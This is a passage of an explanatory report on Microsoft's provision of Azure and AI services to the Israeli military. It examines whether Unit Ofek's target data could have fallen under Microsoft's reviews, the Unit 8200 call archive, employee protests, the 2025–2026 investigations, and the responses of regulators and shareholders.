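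Microsoft's own records might not settle the matter either. A disconnected program saves its usage logs on the customer's machine, and the sample log in the documentation contains only a service name and a quantity. Such a log could show how much text a unit had translated, but not whether the text came from a maintenance manual or an intercepted call. In May 2025, after its first review of the allegations, Microsoft conceded that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, Fortune reported.

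## How Microsoft and its critics responded

The dispute over Microsoft's work for the Israeli military grew after the January 2025 reports, but Ofek has rarely come up in it. In its statements, Microsoft treats Israel's Defense Ministry as a single customer, and its critics have mostly focused on Unit 8200.

### The Associated Press investigation

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published its own investigation, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), based on internal company data and interviews. It reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The January reports gave a 64-fold rise for the same month, perhaps because they used the whole of September 2023 as their baseline or counted different services. By July 2024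 the military's data on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. He could search the text for people giving each other directions, for example, and then use the military's own AI systems to pinpoint the locations. In this account, Azure processes the intelligence, while separate in-house systems do the targeting. Still, one officer had seen targeting errors based on faulty machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although AP did not report whose translation software was at fault.

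Ofek makes target-generating tools for the air force, so its software could be among the in-house systems the officer meant. But he did not say who built them, and the version of the investigation that Fortune published does not mention Ofek.

### The employee protests

Microsoft employees were already campaigning against the contracts. They had founded a group called No Azure for Apartheid in 2024, according to The National (2026), and wanted the company to cut all ties with the Israeli military. That demand applies regardless of how a unit uses the services, so the protesters would object to Ofek's email accounts as well as to a surveillance archive.

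Microsoft fired one of the organisers, the software engineer Hossam Nasr, in October 2024, after he helped hold an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, for Palestinians killed in Gaza. The following spring, employees interrupted a speech by the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as Combs (2025) reported in *Microsoft Gaza accusations*. In August 2025 workers, former employees and local activists camped at the headquarters. Protesters also held a sit-in at the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and paddled kayaks to the waterfront homes of executives. Nasr said police arrested him at two of that month's protests, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

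Microsoft dismissed four workers who had taken part in protests in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a notice to shareholders. The notice also cites a Bloomberg report that the company asked the FBI for help tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words like "Gaza". The investors argue that this treatment may discourage employees from reporting harm. Microsoft has since opened a channel for staff to raise concerns about its technology anonymously.

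### Microsoft's first review

In a statement on its website on 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had reviewed the allegations internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to find further facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and found no evidence "to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

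Microsoft acknowledged in the statement that the reviews did not cover software on customers' own servers or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies support, because Microsoft cannot see into either. The military says it keeps its attack systems on internal networks, so if Ofek's target databases are there, the reviewers could not have examined them. If Ofek bought only messaging software, the finding may be correct but gives no information about the databases.

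Microsoft added that militaries typically use their own software, or products from defence companies, for surveillance and operations of this kind, and that it had not supplied any such software to the ministry. This fits what is known of Ofek, though software the unit wrote itself could still use Microsoft's services.

Nasr called the statement a "PR stunt", and No Azure for Apartheid asked for the full report, according to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but wanted to know how the military was using Microsoft's products on the government's own servers. Microsoft declined to comment further and did not tell AP whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military during the review, or explain how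 its AI had helped process the intelligence used to select targets.

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, was struck that a company was setting terms of use for a government at war. But such terms have little effect if the company cannot check whether the customer follows them.

### The archive of phone calls

On 6 August 2025, less than three months after the first review, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. The first review had not uncovered this. According to Globes' *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians* (2025), the newspaper spoke to 11 sources at Microsoft and in the unit. Three sources in the unit said the cloud platform had made it easier to prepare air strikes and other operations.

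According to The Decoder's summary of the Guardian's reporting, Unit 8200 had a "customised and segregated area" within Azure. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland. It was unclear whether all of this data belonged to the unit.

The Dutch total equals 11.5 petabytes, or about 85% of the 13.6 petabytes that AP reported for the whole military in July 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different dates. If most of the Dutch data was the call archive, Ofek and the dozens of other units that used Azure probably stored fairly little there. They could still have stored target records, which take up far less space than audio. A bank of 100,000 targets with 10 megabytes of data each would fill one terabyte.

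The archive could have contributed to air strikes without Ofek using Azure, if analysts copied a location from a recorded call into a target bank on the military's own servers. Nothing published shows that Ofek's software handled targets found this way.

### The cut-off of September 2025

Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, with technical help from a consulting company. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the Defense Ministry. The services included cloud storage and AI. The reviewers had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands.

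The investigators had not opened any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not read customers' content in this type of investigation. They worked from the company's financial records, internal documents and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access". Microsoft's May finding of no evidence is therefore weak reassurance about any other unit, including Ofek, since no comparable group of insiders has described what Ofek kept on Azure.

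No source reports that Ofek lost any services. Smith did not name the unit that did, but GeekWire and other outlets identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft would not confirm this to AP, whose report SecurityWeek carried, or explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to another of its hundreds of Azure subscriptions. Investor Advocates for Social Justice puts the number of active subscriptions at 635 or more. An Israeli security official told AP that the decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the IDF.

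### Whether the rule covers target data

Microsoft based the decision on a rule against providing technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, which means collecting information about a whole population, most of whom are not suspected of anything. A target bank covers only selected targets. The record of a rocket launcher may contain a location, photographs and a recommended bomb, but no civilian's private communications. The record of a suspected militant may draw on intercepted calls, but Smith did not say whether the rule covers the conclusions analysts draw from recordings as well as the recordings themselves. An air force unit could therefore keep target data on Azure without clearly breaking the rule.

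Other terms are more relevant to air strikes. According to the May statement, customers may not use Microsoft's cloud or AI in a way that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations" or affects people "in any way that is prohibited by law". If the legal condition applies to both restrictions, as AP understood it, a customer may store targets as long as the strikes are lawful. If it applies only to the second, any database for planning air strikes would seem to break the terms, since strikes are meant to inflict harm.

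Globes reported that a senior Microsoft official told the Guardian the company had also told Israel not to use its products to identify attack targets. Such a ban could apply to Ofek's target-generating tools if they used Microsoft's services. It would apply less clearly to a database that only stores targets people had already chosen, and it might not cover email between the officers involved. In its published statements, Microsoft does not apply either the harm clause or this ban to a particular air force system.

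In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) warned that Israel's use of data-driven systems and AI to inform targeting in Gaza raised serious concerns under the laws of war, especially the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. To judge whether a unit had met that duty, investigators would need to know what its target list contained and how officers had used it, not just that the unit had kept it on Azure.

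### Microsoft Israel and the final summary

In spring 2026 Microsoft sent investigators to Israel to examine the sales department that handled the Defense Ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. They questioned the head of the Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Globes described the problem with Unit 8200 as apparently "only the tip of the iceberg" and reported that headquarters was looking into other units. Ofek may have been one of them, but Globes did not name them.

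Haimovich left at the end of May, and Microsoft temporarily put the Israeli office under its French subsidiary. Several managers in the office's governance department also left. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praised Haimovich's record and announced his move to "a new professional path" in technology and AI. Microsoft declined to respond to Globes, whose account relies partly on an unnamed source in the software market. The EFF complained that the public should not have to infer the connection between the departure and the investigation.

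Divided loyalty may have been part of the difficulty. People familiar with the inquiry told Ynet that it had examined how employees in Tel Aviv balanced their duties to the company against their support for the IDF (*Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*). Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists there. Ofek also relies heavily on reservists, but there is no report of a similar overlap between its staff and Microsoft's.

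In June 2026 Microsoft published its last account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply in conflict zones, and more guidance for employees. It also said it would review how it manages security clearances outside the United States. That review could matter for secret units like Ofek if clearance rules prevent local employees from telling headquarters what a customer does, though the summary does not describe such a case.

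The summary does not mention Ofek. It confirms that Microsoft still sells the ministry software, engineering services, Azure and AI, including translation. Investor Advocates for Social Justice criticised the summary for giving no specific findings, such as whether the military had used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza, and for setting no deadlines for the promised changes. The summary briefly outlines the investigators' methods, but not in enough detail for an outsider to check their conclusions.

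The military seems to be moving away from Azure. Globes reported estimates that by May 2026 its computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft with mainly simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. If Ofek bought only email and chat, those are the kind of services that would stay with Microsoft. Globes did not report which units had moved or what data they had taken.

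A move to Amazon or Google would make it harder for a supplier to intervene as Microsoft did. According to Globes, both companies are believed to have agreements with Israel that let the government collect data more freely and make it difficult for the companies to cancel services on their own.

### Regulators and shareholders

The call archive also led the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to complain in December 2025 to the Data Protection Commission in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters. The council asked the commission to investigate Microsoft's processing of data for the Israeli military (Law Society of Ireland, *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*, 2025). The complaint cited allegations by employees that the company had helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists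 Say*, 2025). The commission confirmed that it was assessing the complaint. European data protection law could matter for Ofek only if the unit had kept personal information on Microsoft's European servers, and no source shows that it did.

A coalition of legal groups warned Microsoft in late 2025, and again on 7 December 2026, that the company's contracts with Israel's military and government might contribute to war crimes and genocide, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The second letter called for an independent investigation into all Microsoft contracts with the Israeli government that may contribute to serious violations of international law. Such an investigation could include Ofek's orders.

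In December 2025, Microsoft shareholders rejected a proposal that the company assess how well it prevents customers from misusing its AI and cloud services. The proposal received 26.34% of the vote, according to PRI in *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on such votes, supported the proposal, while Glass Lewis, another advisory firm, opposed it. The National (2025) reported that Microsoft's board argued the company's human rights checks were already robust and followed United Nations principles.

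Investors filed a similar proposal for the annual meeting on 8 December 2026. Its backers held more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. The proposal is broader than the rule Microsoft applied to Unit 8200 because it covers violations of international humanitarian law, which governs air strikes. But the investors are asking for a report on Microsoft's own checks, and that report could be thorough without mentioning Ofek or any other customer.
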